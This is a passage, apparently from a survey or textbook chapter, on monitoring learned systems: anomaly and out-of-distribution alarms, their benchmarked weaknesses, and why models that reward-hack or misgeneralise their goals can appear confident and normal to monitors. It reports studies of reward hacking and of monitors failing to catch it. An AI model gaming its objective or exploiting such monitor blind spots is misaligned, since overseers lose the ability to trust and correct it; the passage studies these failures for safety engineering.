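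A fourth approach trains a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training data and gives each input a probability density p(x). The anomaly score is −log p(x). Kernel density estimation is a simple version that places a small bump of probability on every training example and adds them up, but it works poorly when inputs have many dimensions. A related method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

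A designer can set a threshold for any of these scores without any anomalous examples. Flagging everything above the 95th percentile of scores on held-out normal data gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The miss rate is unknown until someone tests the monitor on particular anomalies.

### Accumulating evidence over time

A camera delivering 30 images a second would trigger such a monitor more than once a second on ordinary roads. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes vehicle monitors that instead combine evidence from many scores.

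The first step turns each score into a p-value, the share of held-back normal examples that are at least as strange as the new input. If four of 100 are, p = 0.04. The p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for inputs from the same source as the normal examples, and is usually small for strange inputs.

The second step treats each p-value as the result of a bet that pays

b(p) = ε p^(ε − 1), with ε between 0 and 1.

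With ε = 1/2 this is 1/(2√p), so a gambler who stakes 1 gets back 2.5 when p = 0.04 and only 0.5 when p = 1. The bet is fair when p is evenly spread, because the average payout is ∫₀¹ ε p^(ε − 1) dp = 1. A gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly stakes everything will on average still have 1, as long as the p-values are independent and nothing has changed. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If many p-values are small, the gambler's wealth grows quickly. By Markov's inequality, the chance that wealth exceeds 20 after a given number of fair bets is at most 1 in 20, so large wealth is evidence of a new source. To avoid relying on one choice of ε, Koutsoukos averages over all of them:

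M = ∫₀¹ b(p₁) × … × b(p_N) dε.

The third step is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a procedure from the 1950s for detecting lasting changes. It keeps a running total S, adds the latest value of M, subtracts a fixed allowance δ, and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + M_t − δ).

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. (Koutsoukos adds the previous value of M instead of the latest, which delays the alarm by one step.)

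The table shows the procedure applied to eight invented images, with ε = 1/2, δ = 2 and τ = 10. Each M is the product of the payouts for the current image and the one before it, and the payout before the first image is set to 1.

| Image | p-value | Payout b(p) | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.56 | 0.06 |
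| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 | 15.25 |

The third image is as strange as the sixth and seventh, but the total falls back because the next images are ordinary. After three strange images in a row, the total passes 10 and triggers the alarm. A higher τ or δ would give fewer false alarms but a longer delay before detection.

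Successive video frames resemble each other, so their p-values are not independent, and over a long drive the martingale can keep growing even when nothing has changed. To reduce this problem, Koutsoukos either uses only a short window of recent frames or generates several random reconstructions of each frame with an autoencoder and computes the martingale from those. Neither method fully restores the guarantee for a real video stream, so designers choose the alarm threshold from data. In a test on airport photographs, Koutsoukos trained the system on aircraft and ground vehicles, and the martingale separated images of these known classes from images of people, the unknown class, with an AUROC of about 0.85.

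### New, wrong and harmful inputs

An anomaly alarm is useful if it coincides with something that matters to the people who rely on the system. People often call an input an "anomaly" without distinguishing whether it comes from a new source, the model gets it wrong, or it leads to harm. Each can occur without the other two.

| Case | New source | Wrong output | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier correctly labels an artificially brightened photograph of a cat | Yes | No | No |
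| A photo album files an ordinary picture of a cat under "dog" | No | Yes | No |
| A car's camera network correctly detects a pedestrian on a familiar road, but the car is going too fast to stop | No | No | Yes |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the first two precisely. Let f(x) be the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. A perfect error detector flags x exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x), so what it flags depends on the model. A perfect OOD detector flags x exactly when x comes from outside the training distribution, so it would flag the same inputs for a good model and a bad one.

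They also point out that "outside the training distribution" has no clear boundary. One of their networks classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they increased the brightness by factors of 2, 3 and 4. These figures don't show where the photographs stop being normal. A monitor that rejected every photograph brightened by a factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevented.

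In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) use a simulated cart that balances a pole to separate novelty from harm. They trained a small neural network to push the cart left or right, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. The controller coped with changes in mass, but did worse as gravity increased and for some pole lengths. For many settings, the likelihood of the cart's movements under the training data dropped sharply even though the run was safe, so an alarm based on likelihood would have raised many false alarms.

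### Monitors tested against errors

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, built 79 test sets to see how well monitors perform as part of a whole system. They trained a small image classifier on German traffic signs or on CIFAR-10, then mixed familiar images with unfamiliar ones of five types: new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts such as snow or rotation, and adversarial images, which are altered to make the classifier fail. If the monitor raised an alarm, the system discarded the classifier's answer.

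Three monitors were tested. The first reconstructed the image and measured the error. The second flagged any input whose internal activations fell outside a box enclosing those seen in training. The third, ODIN, rescaled the classifier's confidence with a very high temperature.

The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. The monitors scored 0.01, 0.23 and 0.03 when German signs were the familiar images and Belgian signs were the new ones. The box monitor, the best of the three, missed 11% of the new signs and wrongly flagged 61% of the familiar ones. ODIN missed none, because it flagged almost everything. Results varied greatly between similar conditions. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow, with no false alarms, but −0.28 in heavy fog, where it flagged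 93% of the familiar images. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random monitor, and found no statistically significant difference between the three.

The monitors made performance worse on familiar images. On German signs, the classifier alone had a correlation of 0.96 with the correct labels. Adding a monitor reduced this to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the system discarded many correct answers.

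These results are strong evidence against installing such monitors with default settings. They are weaker evidence about the underlying scores, since Ferreira and colleagues used one small network and set each threshold by a simple rule on familiar data. A different threshold might have given a better balance of misses and false alarms.

Guérin and colleagues removed that uncertainty by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that made no mistakes about whether an image was familiar or unfamiliar. They could do this because they knew the source of every image. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar ones and used two network designs, for a total of 54 cases. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors the detector caught.

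The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, even with new classes, where every answer is necessarily wrong. The errors it missed were on familiar images. With blurred, brightened, pixelated and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% depends on how common new inputs are. When they are rare, most errors occur on inputs that look normal, and an OOD detector misses those errors. Suppose a classifier gets 8% of familiar images wrong and every new image wrong. If half the images are new, a perfect OOD detector misses 8 of every 108 errors, or about 7%. If only 1% are new, 1,000 images produce 10 errors on new images and about 79 on familiar ones, so the detector misses 89% of the errors.

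Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar images and again by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not rank first on unfamiliar images. A researcher who chose a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

One of their improvements was to build the reference set only from training images that the classifier got right. This raised the box monitor's average detection rate for errors from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision (the share of alarms that are real). This small gain came from adding information about correct answers, which the method otherwise doesn't use.

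### Monitoring the safety property directly

Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts, in three steps, whether the system is about to break a stated safety rule. It does not try to detect unfamiliar inputs.

First, the designers write the rule as a formula that gives a margin. For a small simulated racing car in a corridor, the rule is to stay more than 0.3 metres from every wall for the next five time steps. The margin ρ is the smallest distance to a wall over those steps, minus 0.3. It is positive if the car obeys the rule and negative if it does not.

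Second, a neural network predicts the car's path from its last five positions, which gives a predicted margin ρ̂. Third, the monitor subtracts an allowance C for prediction errors from ρ̂ and raises an alarm if the result is negative. For example, if the predicted path is 0.5 metres from a wall at its closest point, ρ̂ is 0.2, so the monitor raises no alarm when C is 0.15 but raises one when C is 0.25.

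The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a version of conformal prediction that does not need exchangeable data. It adjusts a running error level δ_t after each step:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e_t is 1 if the last prediction was too optimistic by more than the allowance and 0 otherwise. A lower δ_t gives a larger allowance. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each failure lowers δ_t by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when one prediction in ten fails. Over a long run the allowance is therefore large enough about 90% of the time, whatever inputs arrive. This is an average over time, so failures can still cluster at difficult moments such as sharp corners.

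Large allowances cause false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also collected the paths the network had predicted badly and trained additional predictors on them. They tested the monitor on the car in the corridor, after removing five of the 21 distance readings its controller used, and on a racing car that had trained with one other vehicle and was tested with up to five. The warning time is the number of steps from the alarm to the violation, with a maximum of five.

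| Setting | Monitor | Violations detected | Alarms that were real | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five readings missing | Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Five readings missing | With allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Five readings missing | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Five other vehicles | Prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Five other vehicles | With allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
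| Five other vehicles | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

In the corridor, most of the improvement came from retraining, which requires data from the new conditions. On the race track, 41% of the final monitor's alarms were false. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the car's position, the map and every obstacle. A real car would have to get much of this from learned perception, which can also fail on unfamiliar images. The method works because people supply a formula for what must not happen, which an anomaly score lacks. It is harder to apply where nobody can write that formula, for example when checking that a program is a working compiler.

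### The wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the popular out-of-distribution scores are unreliable even at detecting inputs from a new source. A distance score measures how far an input's features are from the training features, and a confidence-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

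In their simplest demonstration, they gave photographs of dogs to a classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two almost entirely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of just 0.54. No other distance formula could have done much better on those features.

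To measure how much information is missing from the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones, so the classifier's performance gives a rough upper limit for scores based on the same features. On a difficult set of new classes for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the limit was an AUROC below 0.95 (1 is perfect), even for a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data.

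A second loss comes from not knowing which features matter. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar examples to select the most useful features, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of new image made the score worse at detecting others, so a designer can't choose the best features without knowing which kind of new image the model will receive.

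Confidence-based scores can flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. A classifier may be unsure about a photograph from its training source because the photograph contains several objects. At a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, four such scores, including energy, missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks trained to classify ImageNet. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, confidence-based scoring missed more than 92% of the examples from two other collections. One of those collections poses the same task, so the model may have answered many of the missed examples correctly even though they were unfamiliar.

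The usual remedies helped only in part:

- Ensembles became less useful as training data increased, because more data reduces the networks' disagreement even about inputs of a new kind.
- Training a network to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection of most new classes, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for new inputs that resembled the examples of "other" used in training. A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", later recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice.

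Li and colleagues' evidence is strongest for new inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. They do not claim that out-of-distribution detection is useless or that telling dogs from cats is hard. They agree that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, and they recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source.

### What training data cannot settle

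That probability depends on something that normal examples do not contain. If a share π of inputs comes from a new source, Bayes' rule gives

P(new | x) = π p_new(x) / [π p_new(x) + (1 − π) p_old(x)].

More training data gives a better estimate of p_old, but no information about p_new or π. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half of all inputs are new. If the new inputs are also normally distributed, with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, an input of 1 has a 50% chance of being new. If their mean is −2 instead, the same input has a 2% chance of being new, even though the training data is identical.

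A perfect model of the familiar inputs may therefore not make the best detector. Li and colleagues show this with the case where the mean is 2. With the correct model of familiar inputs, the anomaly score depends on the distance from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar inputs very far to the left ranks larger numbers as more anomalous, which happens to be correct in this case, and gets 0.92. Real generative models behave similarly. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, its OOD detection improved.

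Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved general limits of this kind. They consider families of paired sources, each pair with an old source and a new one. They call OOD detection learnable for a family if a single algorithm, given only examples from the old source, approaches the lowest error its type of classifier can achieve on every pair as the number of examples grows. No algorithm can do this when the family contains every possible pair, including pairs whose sources overlap, except in trivial cases. Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the classifiers have limited flexibility.

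The same work shows that detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions. For example, it is enough that the old and new sources never produce the same input, that the number of possible inputs is finite, and that the network is large enough to separate the two sources' inputs. These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every new source in a family. Without such a guarantee, a detector can still work well on the faults a system meets if its designers have guessed correctly what those faults will look like.

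### Agents that act

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its monitor can check transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) as well as single observations. If a robot fires its left engine and drifts left, each reading may look normal even though the combination is impossible.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights and tested each fault on 20 more. For several sensor faults, the best detector was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.998 for readings that randomly dropped to zero and 0.999 for readings with added noise. Subtler faults were much harder to detect. When every observation arrived a few steps late, the best AUROC was 0.70, because each late reading was normal in itself. When the fault changed the lander's motion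 only while the main engine was firing, the best AUROC was 0.64.

PEDM was the best detector, with an average score of 0.87 over all nine faults. It trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how far the actual next state is from the closest prediction. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.65. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) of deviations from normal averaged 0.50, no better than guessing, although it should suit lasting faults like these.

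In November 2026 the same team published a larger test, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). It compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including walking robots and a simple video game, with ten separately trained agents in each. The main results cover the four faults the team could control properly in all six environments: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator.

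ACTI, a new detector, uses one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to infer the previous state. It measures how far the contrast between the two networks' likelihoods is from its usual value at that point in an episode, and averages the result over 20 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate when it detects 95% of faulty steps | Delay before the first alarm, in steps |
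|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.96 | 13% | 11 |
| PEDM | 0.92 | 22% | 13 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 39% | 53 |
| CUSUM | 0.74 | 51% | 183 |

The delays are for a stricter threshold, which flags about 5% of normal steps. Even this threshold flags about 50 steps in a normal episode of 1,000. Short delays are also hard to interpret, because an alarm that sounded at random on 5% of steps would first sound after 20 steps on average.

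The backward network, which was the original idea, gave no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward network had about the same AUROC and raised the alarm two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Late observations remained hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.68 for ACTI in the two environments where this could be tested.

Another result casts doubt on how researchers usually test such detectors. The team took episodes with no fault and labelled the later part of each as faulty. Eight of the 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect the imaginary fault, because their scores drift as an episode goes on. The main tests avoid this by comparing each faulty step with the same step of a matching normal episode. Giving the detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot that lacked this precaution and used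 a single agent, but the gain was 0.01 in the full study.

### The case for keeping the alarm

The best reply to these criticisms is that OOD alarms catch gross changes with little computation. A camera that sends black frames or a sensor stuck at zero can be dangerous, and detecting either fault does not require a theory of every possible new input. The near-perfect results for sensor faults on the lunar lander support this. In the November study, ACTI took less than two microseconds to score a transition, and the Mahalanobis distance took far less. Both need only normal data, so an operator can add them to an existing system without collecting examples of failure.

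The drawbacks of anomaly detectors depend on the setting. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, the monitor took about 96% of the processing time for each image because it did more work than the small classifier it watched. Mittag and colleagues caution that false alarms also cause unnecessary shutdowns. A detector that is excellent at spotting missing readings can be nearly useless for late ones, so an operator needs a separate test for each important fault.

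The reply covers broken sensors and changed surroundings better than it covers changed objectives. Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards in their recorded episodes. None of the 15 detectors used rewards as input, so their scores did not change. A control detector that did use them had an AUROC that rose from 0.51 for the smallest changes to 0.96 for the largest.

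## Why a model that games its objective can look confident and normal

An anomaly score that ignores rewards can miss a model that games its objective, and so can a confidence signal. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A confidence signal estimates the model's chance of success on the target that its designers used to train or calibrate it.
- A gaming model succeeds on that target.
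- If training rewarded the gaming, the model has met similar situations and produced similar outputs many times before.
- So a gaming model need not have low confidence, and its input need not look unfamiliar.

A monitor cannot rely on gaming to come with low confidence or a strange input, though it can, for example when a model tries an exploit that has never earned it a reward.

### Confidence in passing the tests

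If the correctness score is weak, the calibration training of Damani and colleagues would teach a model to be confident when it games the score. Suppose the task is to write a compiler, the score is 1 when the program passes the visible tests, and the model submits a lookup table that is certain to pass. Their formula gives a reward of 1 if the model states 100% confidence, but 0 if it states 0%, the true chance that the table is a working compiler.

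A developer could instead ask the model for the chance that the program compiles other C code correctly. But it is difficult to train the model to answer such questions honestly when nobody can check the answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine. One possible system answers every question with its own best estimate, while another answers with whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. The two agree on every question the developers can check, so feedback on those questions cannot favour the honest one.

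Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not give the probability that the system will be dishonest. When a developer asks, a model may well admit that its table is useless, but its training does not guarantee this.

### How training makes gaming familiar

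*SimHack* (2026) gives a concrete case of a target that rewards gaming and honest work equally. The reward in its two coding environments is

r = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [the code passes the reference tests or a weaker check],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A program that compiles and passes either check earns the full 3.5. In one environment, the model can write its own test function, which the weaker check then runs. In the other, it can hard-code the outputs of the examples it has seen. A confidence signal calibrated on this reward should be equally high for a real solution and for a reliable hack.

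Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded outputs more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse models that learn from a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each response. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses: a correct one, a hack that the verifier also accepts, and one that it rejects. Each response has its own logit. Let p_G be the probability of the correct response, p_H the probability of the hack, and p their sum. Under idealised training in very small steps,

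rate of change of log(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

If p_H is 0.4 and p_G is 0.2, the rate is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The hack gains on the correct response, even though both earn the same reward, because the model produces the hack more often and training therefore reinforces it more. If the model starts out producing the correct response more often, the correct response gains instead. In a real network the responses share parameters, so the result also depends on how reinforcing one response affects the others.

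Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but wrong digits before them, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier. The model began with 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

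The researchers did not measure confidence, but a calibrated estimate of the chance of acceptance would have averaged about 99%. Copying the hint had also become the model's normal behaviour, so an anomaly detector whose reference set came from late in training would have flagged the correct answers as unusual.

Training can also reward confidence directly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a reward for low entropy, which gave a language model more reward for being more confident in each token. In one run, accuracy on a coding benchmark peaked at 15.8% after 20 steps and then fell to 8.3%. By the end, the model produced about 8,200 tokens of degenerate text per answer, with an entropy of about 0.007. A monitor that flagged high entropy would have missed this failure. *Know When to Explore* (2025) addressed a similar problem with a certainty reward by rescaling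 the values within each group of answers, so that the model could not gain reward through extreme probabilities. These cases show that confidence can fail badly as a warning signal when it is part of the reward. They are weaker evidence about gaming in ordinary training, where confidence is only a side effect.

### Accurate and hazardous

Safety engineers have terms for components that do well by their own standard and still cause harm. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a learned component can put a larger system into a dangerous state, based on whether designers anticipated the component's output and whether that output was accurate.

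Accuracy here means that the output is close to the best one by the component's own objective. For a classifier, that is the correct label, and for a system trained by reinforcement learning it is the action that earns the most reward. Safety has a separate standard, a threshold on the state of the whole system, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. An output can therefore be inaccurate and safe, or accurate and unsafe. The four hazard contribution modes cover the unsafe outputs:

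| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance to lane markings, but road workers have removed those markings and they no longer apply |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the system place the lane boundaries farther away than they are |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft takes the action its training rewarded and turns into the path of another aircraft |
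| Unexpected with error | A camera network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

In the aircraft example, the learned component avoids collisions. Banking left is a legitimate way to do this in some situations, so training can reward it. But when two aircraft suddenly meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, which takes them apart because they face opposite directions. If the unmanned aircraft banks left while the other banks right, both turn towards the same side and may collide.

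The component's confidence could be high throughout, because it has chosen the action its objective favours. Whether the encounter looks unfamiliar depends on the training data. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference between the training data and real operation is one cause of unexpected outputs, and an anomaly detector might catch that difference. But if training included many head-on encounters in which the other aircraft flew straight on, this one would look normal until the other aircraft turned.

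Smith and colleagues recommend including known hazards in the training data and penalising them in the objective. For hazards that designers did not anticipate, they rely more on run-time defences, such as monitors that detect outputs outside stated safety bounds. A monitor that blocks left turns in head-on encounters would prevent this collision because somebody has programmed the rule of the air into it. The compiler's lookup table is likewise accurate on the visible tests but hazardous to anyone who relies on it.

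### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation seems easier for an input alarm to catch, because it appears when the situation changes. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

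Unlike a gaming model, this agent fails on its training target. It gets no reward when it misses the coin, so a monitor with access to the reward would detect the failure, but in most real deployments nobody computes a reward.

The agent's estimate of its success would not have exposed the problem. The training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), also trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the agent will get from each state. On 950 images from the game, the critic's prediction was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A monitor that treated this prediction as confidence would have rated the agent most confident at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there.

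Competent behaviour does not reveal which goal a model is pursuing. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that each policy's path came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than from a rule with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 both for a policy that reached the goal wherever it was and for one that went to the goal's old position, but 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation distinguishes competent policies from broken ones, but distinguishing the right goal from the wrong one also requires the reward.

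More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Both changes give the agent evidence that the coin matters rather than the end of the level, but designers can supply that evidence only if they have thought to distinguish the two goals.

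*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that make better use of rare evidence. If the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, a policy that ignores it loses little average reward. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible reward, and minimax-regret training minimises the largest expected regret on any kind of level. Ignoring the coin leads to high regret on the levels where it is out of place, so this training discourages it even though those levels are rare. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation, as it defines it, cannot occur when this training comes close to its optimum. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

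Another approach is to predict an agent's learned goal from how it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this with more than 100 training pipelines and tested each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Asking for help when unsure

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether alarms could help the CoinRun agent. At each step, a rule compared a signal with a threshold set on ordinary levels, then either let the agent act or handed the step to an expert, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared methods that handed over the same share of steps.

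Five of the signals came from the agent's action probabilities, including its highest probability and its entropy. All five did better than no help, with no significant differences among them. But the alarms went off most often at the far right wall, after the agent had already missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the misplaced coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which learns to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It worked better than the confidence signals on the agent's internal features, but barely better on the raw image, possibly because the coin takes up very few pixels.

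Calling the expert at random, for the same share of steps, worked significantly better than using the confidence signals and about as well as using the anomaly detector. Much of the alarms' apparent benefit may therefore have come from having an expert act at all. Random calls probably helped more than the confidence signals because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert often took over before the agent had passed the coin.

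Better timing was possible. Trinh and colleagues trained two more handover rules directly on the test levels, which designers cannot normally do. Both performed far better than the other methods, but they learned different strategies:

| Input to the handover rule | Steps handed over when the coin was present | Steps handed over when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

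The rule that used the image learned to call the expert when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The rule that used the agent's features called the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, and its calls did not seem to depend on the coin's position. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin. Training had never made this necessary, since running right was enough. If they are right, no confidence or anomaly signal computed from those features could have detected the misplaced coin. The evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm, so other agents may represent more of the things they don't act on.

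A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), supports the general caution. It compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, and tested more than 2,600 handover rules in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method was the best in more than three environments, and calling the expert at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, in 10 of the 19. Among rules trained with access to the test tasks, those that used the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

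However, this study is weaker evidence about unintended goals. In its version of CoinRun, the test levels differ in difficulty but not in the coin's position, so the agent fails mainly for lack of skill. Confidence is better suited to detecting that kind of failure, because an agent that does not know how to pass an obstacle may spread its probability over several actions.

*When to ASK* (2026) replaces the expert with a language model, which the agent queries when uncertain. A language model probably encodes the fact that players of such games collect coins. But if the agent is confident while it runs past the coin, it never queries the language model about the coin.

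### What a training record cannot show

The CoinRun results concern particular detectors, and someone might build a better one. Moya and colleagues prove a limit for every monitor that has only the training record. This record contains all the prompts, responses and verifier decisions, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It therefore includes any confidence signal computed from the model's probabilities and any anomaly score that uses earlier responses as its reference set. The verifier's decisions are the only information about correctness in the record.

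Let R(x, y) = 1 if the verifier accepts response y to prompt x, and c(x, y) = 1 if the response is correct. A hack is a response with R = 1 and c = 0. Moya and colleagues assume the verifier accepts every correct response, so c is never greater than R.

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that picks the correct reading from a pair, and the verifier only tests that (3, 5) gives 5. Answer A returns the larger number, and Answer B returns the second number. The verifier accepts both, but whether either is correct depends on what the developer wants.

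| World | What the developer wants | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | The larger reading, from pairs that are always in ascending order | Correct | Correct |
| Larger | The larger reading, from pairs in any order | Correct | Hack |
| Latest | The second reading, from pairs in any order | Hack | Correct |

Suppose we train the same model in each world, with the same random choices. The model produces the same first answer, the verifier makes the same decision, and the training algorithm makes the same update. The next answer is therefore the same too, and the three records stay identical however long training lasts. If the trained model gives A with a probability of 70%, B with 20%, and rejected answers with 10% in one world, it does so in all three.

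This prevents the monitor from detecting whether there are any hacks. If it raises an alarm with 30% probability in the Larger world, where B is a hack, it does so with the same probability in the Sorted world, where there are no hacks. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC for telling the two worlds apart is 0.5.

Knowing that hacks exist rules out the Sorted world, but the monitor still cannot identify which answers are hacks. A monitor that flags answers with a probability below 50% flags B, which is right in the Larger world, but in the Latest world it flags the correct answer and passes the hack. A monitor that flags A instead is right in the Latest world and wrong in the Larger world. For any accepted answer, the monitor's chances of error in these two worlds sum to 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

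Changes to training face the same obstacle. Moya and colleagues wanted updates that make hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer, and simulated a standard penalty on the size of the reward gradient. They judged the results under two definitions of correctness, where the hacks under one were the correct answers under the other. No update met the requirement under both. Without the penalty, every update met it under the first definition and none did under the second. With the strongest penalty, none met it under the first and fewer than 25% did under the second.

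### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every definition of correctness compatible with the verifier, but a monitor may still work well under the definition the developer has in mind. The three worlds above seem plausible only because the prompt is vague. If the prompt had been "the larger of two readings in any order", anyone who understands English would reject the Latest world. The record contains the prompt, but connecting its words to the correct answer takes knowledge that is not in the record. In the same way, a reader knows that someone who asks for a C compiler does not want one that compiles only the test programs.

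The limit therefore matters most for monitors that have no understanding of the task, such as a threshold on entropy or on distance from earlier outputs. Outside knowledge can also make the record useful. If earlier inspections showed that hacks in some task were much shorter than real solutions, the length of a response would become evidence. The outside knowledge can take several forms:

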